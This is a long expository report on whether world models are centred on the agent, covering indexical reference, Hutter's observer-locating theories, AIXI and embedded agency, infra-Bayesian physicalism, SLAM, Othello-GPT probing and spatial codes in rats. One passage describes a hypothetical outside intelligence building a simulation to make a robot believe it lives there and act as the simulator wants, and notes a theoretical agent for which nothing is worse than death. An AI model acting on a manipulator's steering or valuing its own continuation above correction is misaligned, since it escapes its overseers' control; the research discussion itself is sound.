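Several readers made the same complaint about *Puzzles for Physicalists*. Even if all reference is indexical, they said, that is a fact about reference and not about the things we refer to. "Fundamental" can mean fundamental to semantics or fundamental to what exists, and Taylor had argued only for the former. She replied in a further post, *The Absurdity of Un-referenceable Entities*. She takes her critics to be suggesting that parts of the world may lie beyond the reach of reference, and argues that this suggestion defeats itself:

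1. Suppose that there are things nobody can refer to.
2. The phrase "things nobody can refer to" refers to them.
3. So somebody can refer to them after all, which contradicts the supposition.

The obvious reply, which a reader of the post made, is that the phrase refers to a class and not to its members. If R(a, x) means that agent a can refer to x as a particular thing, the supposition is

- ∃x ¬∃a R(a, x),

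or in words, there is something that no agent can refer to as a particular thing. The letter x is a variable here, not a name. Similarly, someone can say that the Stanford library contains books that nobody will ever mention, and she hasn't thereby mentioned any of them.

Taylor accepts that "un-referenceable entities" could refer to a class. But she thinks that if I say there is an un-referenceable thing with certain further properties, I seem to be referring to a particular thing. The reader answered that I am still referring to a class, though it may have only one member. Whether I also refer to that member depends on whether fitting a unique description is enough for reference. If it is, Taylor's contradiction follows, but she has to accept that reference doesn't always need a causal route. If it isn't, there is no contradiction, because I could be unable to refer to something even if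 it were the only thing that fit my description.

Taylor might take a middle course and accept descriptions that start from the speaker. She says that people in the past could have referred to modern discoveries as the things that would be known in 500 years, a description that starts from their own time. In the same way, I can talk about the star nearest to a point 100 billion light years away in that direction, although no light from there has had time to reach me. My position fixes the starting point and the direction, and the description then identifies the star. This view keeps the idea that reference starts from the agent, but drops the requirement of a causal route between the agent and the thing. It also wouldn't let us refer to things that have no spatial or temporal relation to us, if there are any.

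Step 2 has a further difficulty. In the discussion of her earlier post, Taylor argued that "the world" must be a reference or else mean nothing. A reader pointed out that "vampire" and "werewolf" have different meanings although neither refers to anything. Taylor replied that, in her sense, a reference needn't have a referent, so "the nearest vampire" may be a reference. But in that sense, "things nobody can refer to" can also be a reference without a referent, so calling it a reference doesn't show that anyone has referred to such things.

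Another reader asked about the real numbers, most of which seem to have no name because there are more of them than finite expressions. Set theory proves that some real numbers have no definition in a weaker language, such as the language of arithmetic. Mathematicians who prove this are talking about numbers that the weaker language can't single out. The argument is less straightforward for the language of set theory itself, because standard set theory can't define its own notion of definability and even has models in which every object has a definition.

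In reply to such cases, Taylor accepts that some agent might be unable to refer to something *we* can refer to. But she finds it absurd for me to believe that I can't refer to something when I am talking about it. She is right if talking about something means singling it out. But I can also believe, without singling anything out, that there are things I'll never be able to single out, which is all her critics needed.

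Her argument resembles one that George Berkeley made in 1710. He claimed that nobody can conceive of a tree existing unconceived, because anyone who tries is conceiving of it. Even if we can't think of a tree without thinking of it, the tree might not depend on our thoughts. Similarly, even if everything in the world can be referred to from some standpoint, the things themselves might not depend on standpoints. Every photograph of a mountain is taken from somewhere, but surveyors can use photographs from many positions to draw a map that doesn't show where any camera was.

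## Whether a map can be separated from the agent's place in it

Surveyors can finish a map of a mountain before any hiker uses it, and a hiker who uses it must still find out where on it she is. One view divides all knowledge of the world in this way. A complete physical description of the universe, past, present and future, would be a perfect world model, and a separate pointer would give the agent's place in it. Lewis's two gods have the complete description but lack the pointer, since neither knows which god he is. On this view, agents in different places could share one world model and differ only in their pointers.

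The view that a map can be separated from the agent's place in it fits an almanac well. An almanac's prediction that the Moon will cover the Sun over a certain valley at a certain hour is true or false whoever reads it. But a reader who doesn't know where and when she is can't test it against what she sees. An agent needs its world model largely to predict what will reach its own senses and what its own actions will lead to.

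### The address of a record

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the universe predicts an observer's data only if it also locates the observer. His most extreme example is a short program that writes out the whole numbers in binary, one after another, without gaps:

- 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, … → 11011100101…

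A program of a few lines can generate an output that contains every finite string of 0s and 1s. If we encode a camera's recordings as a string of bits, the output contains everything the camera has recorded so far and everything it will have recorded by next year. In one sense the program describes everything, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the camera will record next.

Suppose the record so far is 1,000 bits long and begins with a 1. It is then some number in binary, and the program prints it on reaching that number. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ numbers with k binary digits, so the numbers with fewer than 1,000 digits take up

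- 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + … + 999 × 2⁹⁹⁸ = 998 × 2⁹⁹⁹ + 1 bits.

The record comes after all of these, so its address in the output is a number of 1,009 or 1,010 bits, and writing down the record takes fewer bits. A few records also appear earlier by chance, but only 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 addresses have 990 bits or fewer, so fewer than one in a thousand of all 1,000-bit records can start at such an address. If a record has a simple pattern, such as a thousand 1s, its address has a short description, but so does the record itself.

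Even the address wouldn't determine the next bit of the record. When the program gets to the numbers with 1,001 digits, it prints the record once with a 0 after it and once with a 1. To choose between these, the camera would need the address of a longer record, which depends on the missing bit. Hutter calls such a theory "a theory of nothing".

He therefore evaluates theories in pairs. A program q generates a universe, and a program s reads that universe and extracts what one observer records. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's record so far without a mistake, Hutter prefers the one with the smallest total

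- Length(q) + Length(s).

For the program that prints every string, q is tiny but s has to contain the whole record. For ordinary physics, q is longer and s is much shorter. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Finding one person in the universe it describes would take far fewer bits.

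| What one has to pick out | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, among all stars that have ever existed | about 3 × 10²² | 75 |
| The Earth, among the Sun's planets | 8 | 3 |
| One person, among those alive | about 7 billion | 33 |

The total is 111 bits, less than one per cent of even the shorter program. Hutter uses these figures to explain why it was worth no longer placing ourselves at the centre of the universe. A young child is always at the point (0, 0, 0) of its own world, so it never has to locate itself. Each later model, centred on the Earth, the Sun or nothing in particular, made people slightly harder to locate but described far more of what they saw.

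He works through one of these steps using the astronomical tables available in 1600. A model with the Earth at the centre describes the tables fairly directly, so its s is simple. A model with the Sun at the centre has a simpler q, but its s has to convert positions around the Sun into positions as seen from the Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better exactly when

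- Length(q₍Earth₎) − Length(q₍Sun₎) > Length(s₍Sun₎) − Length(s₍Earth₎).

This inequality also shows that a theorist can move information between the description of the world and the instructions for finding the observer in it. Hutter considers a program that runs every possible program and so generates every computable universe. An observer who uses it as q has to specify her universe in s, so s must contain the laws of her physics. The resulting pair is only a fixed number of bits longer than the ordinary one. Hutter suggests that the best pair separates objective knowledge, in q, from subjective knowledge, in s. But if moving all of physics from q to s adds so little length, this separation is much less firm than the one between a library plan and its dot.

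The pairs support the position claim well, at least for an agent that wants to predict its own data. Hutter assumes that the universe is computable and that an observer's experience is a single string of bits, but the problem with the short program doesn't depend much on either assumption. His argument doesn't support the format claim, because q can describe the universe without mentioning the observer. His s also doesn't specify the present moment, as a pointer normally would. It picks out a whole lifetime of observations, and the present is simply the point the record has reached.

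### A hypothesis with a slot in it

Hutter is also known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment while acting in it. AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. To predict how a sequence continues, Solomonoff considers every program that could have produced it so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, Hutter extended this to an agent whose actions may affect what it observes. A hypothesis is now a program p that takes in the agent's actions a and returns its percepts e, each of which consists of an observation and a reward:

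- p(a₁, …, a₍t₎) = e₁, …, e₍t₎

AIXI discards the programs that disagree with the percepts it has received, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward on a weighted average of the rest. Its hypotheses are centred by construction, because each one only has to specify which percepts follow from AIXI's own actions. AIXI therefore never has to identify which inhabitant of the world it is. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AIXI's environment to something made with "a slot which the agent fits into".

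AIXI's hypotheses are centred only at their inputs and outputs. Suppose the robot on the ring has a perfect sensor. One program for predicting its readings stores a list of the four cells with their doors, keeps a counter for the robot's present cell, and looks up the entry at the counter. Another repeats "door, door, no door, no door". The first contains an allocentric map with a pointer, while the second describes only what the robot will meet next. Because the robot always moves on by one cell, the two make the same predictions, and AIXI compares them by length alone. If we ignore actions, each of Hutter's pairs is also a program of this kind, since running s on the universe that q generates produces one observer's record. A hypothesis can therefore have inputs and outputs centred on the agent and still contain a description of the world from no point of view.

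The slot causes trouble when the agent is part of the world it is learning about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because AIXI assumes its own policy is fixed whatever happens in the environment. None of its hypotheses allows a flood in the server room to change how it makes decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that AIXI is uncomputable while the environments it interacts with are computable, so the agent is computationally more powerful than its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, none of the first one's hypotheses is true, and theorems that assume one of them is true no longer apply.

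The most direct repair is for the agent to predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* studies such an agent, joint AIXI, and reports both positive and negative results about it. Joint AIXI no longer treats actions specially, but it keeps the agent's point of view, because the sequence it predicts still consists of one agent's actions and percepts in the order they occur.

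### Hypotheses that contain the agent

A more thorough repair is to use hypotheses about a world that contains the agent. Learning such a world model is the problem of *naturalised induction*. MIRI suggests that the agent might separately store what it knows about itself by introspection, a hypothesis about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. The essay leaves open whether this is the right structure. It says that babies probably don't learn this way, and that the philosopher Thomas Nagel would call such hypotheses about the universe "views from nowhere", which may be a strange thing for an agent to start from.

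A bridging hypothesis has to do more than mark a location, as a dot on a plan does. For a robot with a camera, it must pick out the camera from everything else in the universe, specify which physical states count as a red pixel, and link the robot's commands to its motors. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* estimates that specifying all this would probably take more bits than specifying the laws of physics. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits sounds very different because it counts only the bits needed to find the observer and leaves the observer's powers of perception for later. Finding the camera may take few bits even if describing how its pixels depend on quantum fields takes many.

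Extra bits may also matter more to an agent than to someone who only predicts. Kosoy and Appel accept that Solomonoff's method learns a bridge rule after a modest number of mistakes. But an agent guessing an n-bit password may need about 2ⁿ attempts if it learns only whether each guess was right.

They have other complaints about agents like AIXI. Suppose such an agent is a robot, and somebody throws a towel over its camera. From the robot's point of view this is a very simple event, since every pixel goes black. Turning a good hypothesis into one on which everything is different after the pixels go black therefore takes few extra bits, so the robot has to take such hypotheses seriously. These hypotheses are physically absurd, because a camera is a complicated object and the laws of nature don't treat it specially. An agent like AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a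 theory such as evolution no credit for explaining how the agent came to exist.

An agent can even favour a false hypothesis because its bridge rule is short. Kosoy and Appel imagine an intelligence in another universe that simulates a robot's surroundings and arranges the simulation so that the robot's observations are very easy to find in it. A robot that prefers short hypotheses might conclude that it was living in the simulation, and then act as the simulator wanted.

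Kosoy and Appel's own agent has no bridge rule to learn. It knows its own source code, a program G. Each of its hypotheses relates the outputs of programs to the physical state of the universe. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical state depends on the program's output.

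For example, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1. According to one hypothesis, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so the bridge transform allows a probability of at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 that the universe isn't running the program. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in either case, the hypothesis would give no reason to think the program was running, but it wouldn't rule this out, since a closer look at the world might reveal some other effect of the program.

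The agent can then locate itself wherever the universe runs G on the agent's own history of actions and observations. This is a kind of self-description, but it is much safer than "the first type 17 robot constructed", which Ismael and Pollock considered brittle. If G is the agent's code, anything that uses the description is running G and therefore fits it. The description can also fit more than one thing. If two gods on two mountains ran the same program on the same history, the program's decision would determine what both of them did, and the theory would not need to identify which god was deciding.

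So the laws of physics in these hypotheses need no privileged viewpoint, but the agent still has to treat one program among all possible programs as its own. It uses G to work out the consequences of its choices and, if it is selfish, to decide which experiences matter. The pointer is now part of what the agent knows about itself rather than part of its hypotheses about the universe.

Kosoy and Appel show that certain AIXI-type hypotheses can be translated into physicalist ones with the same evaluation of each policy. But the translation has to include the agent's source code, and so does any statement of the physicalist's expectations in AIXI's terms. A highly intelligent agent needs long code, so whichever kind of hypothesis it starts with, it will initially find the other kind very improbable.

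The physicalist design has further drawbacks. The agent must have *Knightian uncertainty*, which means that on some questions it considers a set of probability distributions without giving odds on which is right. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't ask how the world would look if the sum were different, so she can't use the lamp test to check whether the world is computing it. According to Kosoy and Appel, with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform implies more or less that every program is always running. The agent must also have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour.

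The oddest drawback is what Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. The agent judges a policy by the worst case its hypotheses allow, and these never rule out that the universe is running more programs than it seems to be, so the agent can't count it as a loss when the universe runs more of them. For example, a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room can't rank seeing neither above any other outcome, however unpleasant the rooms are. Nothing can be worse for such an agent than death, and an extra copy of it can never make matters worse. Humans seem to have preferences that break this rule. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that something is wrong with the theory, and Kosoy later called the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

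They also ask whether it is an objective matter which programs the universe is running. If a hypothesis assumes some fact about programs, the bridge transform always counts that fact as physically present, even though the agent may only have assumed it. They tentatively answer that the agent is part of the universe, so whatever it has learned has left a physical trace in its memory, and another agent who knew this could agree that the fact was present. They leave the question open, so it also remains open whether their theory does without a point of view.

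### Maps with a free origin

Real robots often have to learn a map while working out where they are on it. Engineers call this task *SLAM*, for simultaneous localisation and mapping. A robot's sensors measure where things are relative to the robot, and its wheels give it a rough idea of how far it has moved since the last measurement. In one dimension, a reading of this kind has the form

- reading = x₍j₎ − x₍i₎ + noise,

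where x₍i₎ and x₍j₎ are the positions of two things, one of which may be the robot. If we add the same number c to every position, it cancels out, because (x₍j₎ + c) − (x₍i₎ + c) = x₍j₎ − x₍i₎. The shifted map predicts exactly the same readings, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

Suppose a robot measures the distances between three doors in a straight corridor. It finds door B 4.0 metres beyond door A, door C 3.0 metres beyond door B, and door C 7.3 metres beyond door A. The first two distances add up to 7.0 metres, not 7.3, so the robot looks for the positions that minimise the sum of the squared errors. It changes each distance by ten centimetres, to 4.1, 3.1 and 7.2 metres. The distances are now settled, but they don't determine the doors' coordinates.

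| How the origin is chosen | Door A | Door B | Door C | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A is at 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 0.03 |
| Door B is at 0 | −4.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| The three positions average 0 | −3.77 | 0.33 | 3.43 | 0.03 |
| From initial guesses of 10, 20 and 60 | 26.23 | 30.33 | 33.43 | 0.03 |

The last row uses a method from Carli, Carron and colleagues (2026), in *An exponential-rate consensus-based algorithms for estimation from relative measurements*. In this example, each door has a small device that is given only the distances to its neighbours. Each device starts with an arbitrary guess about its own position, and the devices repeatedly exchange and correct their estimates. Carli and colleagues prove that these estimates converge on the best set of distances, plus a constant that depends only on the initial guesses. In the simplest version, the constant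 is the average of the guesses, which is 30 here. The origin of the resulting map lies about 26 metres before door A, where there may be nothing.

Rotating a map in a plane also leaves every prediction unchanged. In three dimensions, six kinds of movement do so, three shifts and three rotations. *Consistent Distributed Invariant EKF SLAM with Point and Object Features* (2026) shows that the readings give its estimator no information about any of the six. *An Observer Design for Visual Simultaneous Localisation and Mapping with Output Equivariance* (2020) begins with a reference frame that is "unknown fixed but arbitrary". Roboticists usually fix the frame by convention. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends fixing one position and heading, typically the robot's first, at the origin.

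One could take this convention to show that learned maps are centred after all. If a robot puts its starting point at zero, every coordinate in its map is a distance from where it started. One could even say that the origin means what the robot would have meant by "here" when it was switched on.

But this origin stays fixed when the robot moves, so the map is allocentric by the definition used in this report. After an hour in the corridor, the robot needs a separate entry for its present position, which it can't work out from the origin alone. Its engineers could also move the origin to door B without making the robot's predictions any better or worse, as long as they shifted the entry for the robot by the same amount.

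Suppose a robot's map puts door A at 0 and the robot at 1, and the robot expects door B to be 3.1 metres ahead. If we add 2 to the positions of all the doors and the robot, that expectation doesn't change. If we add 2 only to the robot's position, it expects door B to be 1.1 metres ahead, and the next reading will show that it is wrong. The readings can therefore fix where the robot is on its map, but not where the whole map lies in some larger frame. For the position claim, the centre is the robot's place on the map, not the map's origin. A robot that doesn't know the "true" coordinate of door A isn't ignorant of anything, since the door has no coordinate until somebody chooses an origin.

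The robot on the ring with opposite doors could have used a poster to work out which of two cells it was in. In the corridor, though, a poster would only add one more position to shift along with the rest.

The choice of origin does affect how uncertain the robot appears to be. *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (2009) shows that when only one chain of measurements connects each place to the reference point, the variance of the estimate (its expected squared error) grows in proportion to the distance along the chain. Suppose a corridor has ten doors and the robot measures each door only from the one before it, with a variance of 1 square centimetre per measurement. If the robot takes the easternmost door as its origin, it treats that door's position as exact and gives the westernmost door a variance of 9 square centimetres. If it takes the westernmost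 door instead, the two variances are swapped. With either origin, the distance between the two doors has a variance of 9 square centimetres.

### How the robot drops out of its own map

Even though a robot takes all its readings from its own position, that position can cancel out. If it measures the distances to doors A and B from the same spot x, it can subtract one from the other:

- (x₍B₎ − x) − (x₍A₎ − x) = x₍B₎ − x₍A₎

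If a robot measures the positions of two doors relative to itself and subtracts one from the other, the result is the displacement between the doors, with no term for the robot. *RFM-SLAM* (2016) uses this fact in a mapping method. It converts measurements of range and bearing into displacements between landmarks because, in a static world and for a given frame of reference, these don't depend on how the robot moves. The subtraction still requires knowing that the robot was in the same place for both readings. If it moved half a metre between them and didn't detect the movement, the calculated displacement between the doors would be off by half a metre.

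For this reason the robot can't finish its map first and then find itself on it, as someone who buys a surveyors' map can. If it misjudges its own movements, it also misplaces the doors. When it returns to a door it has already mapped and finds it in the wrong place, it has to correct its estimates of its own path as well. In one common method, pose-graph SLAM, the only unknowns are the robot's own past positions and headings, and the surroundings appear only through the measurements that connect them. This ties the map closely to the robot, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that shifting or turning the whole path still doesn't affect its fit to the measurements.

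Once the map is good enough, engineers can delete the robot's position from it and copy the rest to a second robot, which uses its own sensors to find its place. The view of a world model as a description plus a pointer therefore works in practice for such maps, although the first robot had to estimate the two together.

Two robots that have each made a map can also combine them. If door C is at 7.2 on one map and −2.8 on the other, and the maps run in the same direction, adding 10 to every position on the second makes them agree. The robots then have a neutral joint map of the kind Taylor allowed for, on which neither robot's starting point needs to have a special role. In *Consistent Distributed Invariant EKF SLAM*, where several robots exchange estimates, shifting or turning all their maps together likewise leaves the comparison between the maps unchanged.

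The reference claim is independent of this. If robots on the fourth and fifth floors of the library mapped identical corridors, their maps might contain the same numbers. Which floor each map represents would presumably depend on where its readings came from, as with Taylor's dog and its twin. If someone swapped the robots, each could still find its way using the map it had learned on the other floor.

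## What trained networks and brains have been found to represent

An allocentric map in a robot shows only that such a map can work, because engineers decide how the robot stores positions. Brains and trained neural networks develop their representations without anyone choosing the format. If the format claim is true, evolution and training should always produce models that describe things by their relation to the agent. To check this, researchers have to infer the format from the activity of neurons or artificial units, and the categories they start with can affect what they find.

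### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of the squares played and learned to predict the next square. They did not give it the rules, the disc colours or any indication that the squares formed a board.

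Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any game that opened on square C5, one of the four possible openings. The error rate was still 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network with *probes*. A probe is a separate program that learns to predict some feature from a network's internal activity. After each move, a layer of Othello-GPT contains 512 numbers, x. For each square of the board, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of these numbers, one for each possible answer, and chooses the answer with the largest sum:

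- scores = W x

where W is a table of three rows with 512 weights each. A non-linear probe has an extra layer of its own, so it can decode more complicated representations, but it may also do some of the work that the researchers want to attribute to the network.

Li and colleagues trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% when applied to a network with random weights. The non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The network therefore seemed to represent the board, but not in a linear form.

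A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player.

| What the probe reports | Type of probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
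| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

For anyone who knows whose turn it is, the two sets of labels contain the same information. A little algebra shows why a linear probe might still be able to read only one of them. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

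- m × s = 1 for a black disc, and −1 for a white one.

No weighted sum a·m + b·s + c can separate the colours. Scoring black discs as positive requires a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these shows that c must be positive. Scoring white discs as negative requires a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c must also be negative, which is a contradiction. A non-linear probe can compute the product m·s, which does separate them. So if the network stores m and s separately, the non-linear probes of 2022 may have succeeded by converting the network's encoding into the one the researchers used.

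Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", which is similar to Smith's warning about inscription errors. Black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at the board, but the network's input never includes a board.

### Why "mine" and "yours" suit the network

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network alternates between moving for black and moving for white, and that the rules depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. If discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", one rule covers both players: an empty square is a legal move if a line of "yours" runs from it to a "mine". Labelling them by colour would require a second rule with black and white exchanged. Similarly, Pengi's rules for bees could apply to any bee because they didn't specify which one was involved.

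A person using the relative code to keep track of a game would have to relabel every disc already on the board after each move, except the ones the move flipped, because a disc that is "mine" on one turn becomes "yours" on the next if nobody flips it. Othello-GPT avoids this because it computes the position from the whole list of moves each time instead of updating a stored board. Nanda and colleagues found components that attend only to every second move, some to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others to the opponent's.

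A probe can also pick up information that a network never uses, so they changed the network's activity to see whether its predictions would change. To turn a "yours" into a "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activity in each layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. Erasing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

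The predictions therefore depend on the relative code, though perhaps not entirely. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler methods in the endgame, when most empty squares may be legal moves.

A probe may score highly only because the answer is easy to guess from the input. To check for this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated a "floor", the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the network. For Othello, these features recorded who had placed each disc but ignored every flip. They predicted the colours with 80% accuracy, better than the linear colour probe's 74% in this test. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. By Garg's measure, the probe made up 92% of the difference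 between the floor and a perfect score.

### A centre without a self

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is centred on the player about to move, not on the network itself. "Mine" means "belonging to that player". In the notation of centred worlds, t is the point the game has reached and i is the side whose turn it is. The network predicts the moves of both players, so it isn't on either side, and because it was trained on random games, its predictions don't favour winning moves.

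The network must use information about whose turn it is to label pieces "mine" or "yours", but it can then find legal moves from those labels without using the mover's colour. Similarly, the person between two bookshelves needs no dot to mark her position on an egocentric picture, because she is always at its origin. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish moves that would have been legal for the other player from other illegal moves. In the relative code, such an out-of-turn move would trap a line of "mine" pieces between two "yours" pieces.

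The squares are a different matter. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replicated the result with linear probes that reached 99%, and then built a probe that represents squares and owners separately. It has a vector r₍s₎ for each square s, and a vector f for each of the three labels. To represent a whole board, it multiplies each square's vector by the vector for that square's label and adds up the results:

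- B = Σ₍s₎ r₍s₎ f₍y(s)₎ᵀ

where y(s) is the label of square s. This probe also reached 99%, with about 57% as many adjustable numbers as the ordinary linear probes. When Lee and colleagues plotted its vectors for the squares, the rows and columns of the board were visible in the arrangement. Its vectors for the labels separated empty squares from full ones and the current player's discs from the opponent's.

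This looks like a mixed format. The owner of a disc depends on the point of view, but its location doesn't, since square B5 has the same vector whoever is about to move. A fully egocentric description would also give locations relative to the centre, perhaps as a number of squares to the left of the last move. The best-known centred representation in a trained network is therefore egocentric only about who owns each disc, which is where point of view matters to the rules.

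### Replications and a dispute

Several later experiments have found the relative code. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello and on mixtures of two games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Linear probes could decode "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every case. In networks trained on two games, probes trained on one game could be used to alter the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as effectively as that game's own probes.

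These networks sometimes have to infer which game is being played, because the same opening moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found activity in the middle layers that represents this, and by changing it they could make the network apply one set of rules or the other to an ambiguous opening. In a centred world (w, t, i), which game is being played is information about w, whereas the turn belongs to the centre.

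All these games have the same rules for both players, and this symmetry makes relative labels efficient. A game in which black and white follow different rules would better test whether the symmetry explains why networks use such labels. A network might then do better to represent the colours directly.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and compared their internal representations directly. They were sceptical of probes, partly because a probe may rely on accidental correlations and doesn't reveal how a network arranges its information as a whole. A linear transformation could match one model's representations to another's, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy and without any paired examples. They took this as evidence that the models had learned the layout of the board. The result supports the allocentric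 part of the mixed format, but the study didn't test whether the models represent discs as "mine" and "yours".

The dispute is mainly about networks trained on real games. As Cao and colleagues report, Keyon Vafa and others found that Othello-GPT trained on championship games doesn't consistently treat the same board as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. A probe can therefore get the right answers from a network that doesn't apply a world model consistently. The network trained on random games did much better in these tests, so the evidence for its relative code is still good.

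### Two codes in one brain

Neuroscientists have found both formats in rat brains. *Place cells* in the hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. *Grid cells*, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fire at places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. In an open enclosure, both kinds of cell fire in much the same places whichever way the rat is facing, so their code is allocentric.

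An active place cell indicates where the rat itself is. The pattern of cells active at any moment is therefore more like the "you are here" dot on a library plan than the plan itself, though people often call the place-cell system the brain's map. The pattern is allocentric because it gives the rat's position relative to the enclosure.

In 2018, Cheng Wang and colleagues reported that many cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex use an egocentric code. The cells' activity depended on the direction of an item, such as an object or a boundary, relative to the rat. A cell might respond when an object was on the rat's left, wherever the two were in the enclosure.

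To use the two codes together, the brain has to convert between them. If we measure angles clockwise, the conversion is:

- direction in the room = heading + direction from the animal.

Suppose a rat is one metre east and one metre north of a corner and faces east, which is 90° clockwise from north. An object is two metres away on its left, at −90° relative to its heading. Adding the two angles gives 0°, so the object is due north of the rat, one metre east and three metres north of the corner. If the rat turns to face the object, both angles become 0°, and the calculation puts the object in the same place.

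The calculation uses the rat's heading and position, the two things an agent needs according to the position claim. Rats also have *head-direction cells*, which fire when the head points a particular way. Theorists often suggest that the conversion takes place in the parietal and retrosplenial areas of the cortex, where signals about the body and the wider surroundings come together.

These findings count against the format claim if it means that everything in an agent's model must be egocentric, but they don't show that an animal could do without egocentric representations. A rat sees an object from its own position and has to turn its own body to reach it, so it must use something egocentric both in perceiving the object and in moving towards it.

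### Networks trained to navigate

Andrea Banino and colleagues trained an artificial network to track its position from its speed and turns. They reported in 2018 that some of its units had come to fire in a lattice, resembling grid cells. An agent equipped with such a network could navigate to goals and take shortcuts.

The network learned by predicting the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, both of which use an allocentric code. The training task therefore supplied the allocentric frame of reference, although it did not specify a lattice, so the result does not show that navigation itself produces an allocentric map.

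In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained many networks on similar tasks and found that networks could learn to track their position without developing grid-like units. Whether such units appeared depended heavily on the experimenters' choices, such as how they encoded position in the training targets. Grid-like units may therefore reflect those choices more than the demands of the task.

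Models that learn from video get more plainly egocentric data, since every frame is recorded from a particular viewpoint. *Thinking in Space*, a 2024 paper by Jihan Yang and colleagues, tested models that take both video and text by asking them about the layout of rooms shown in recordings. The models did worse than people, mainly because of their spatial reasoning. They judged distances better when they first produced an explicit map of the room. Newer models may not need this help, but the result suggests that a map can be useful even to a model that starts from camera views.

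If a video model correctly predicts what a camera will show next, this can show that it keeps track of an object without showing whether it represents the object's location relative to the room or to the camera. Suppose the camera turns away from a chair and back again, and the model correctly predicts that the chair will reappear. It could have done this by storing the chair's place in the room or by updating the chair's direction from the camera as the camera turned.

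### What follows from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also start from behaviour in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that, for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment.

The theorem depends on some strong assumptions:

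- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time.
- The agent observes the complete state of the environment.
- The agent always chooses the same action when it has the same goal and the same history.

A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may fail, but for every goal it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the policy. Then, for n greater than 1,

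- |P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal (δ = 0), goals with 201 steps guarantee an estimate within 0.05 of the truth. Goals with three steps guarantee only an estimate within 0.5, which is useless. If the agent succeeds half as often as an optimal one, goals need 401 steps to give the same guarantee as 201 steps did.

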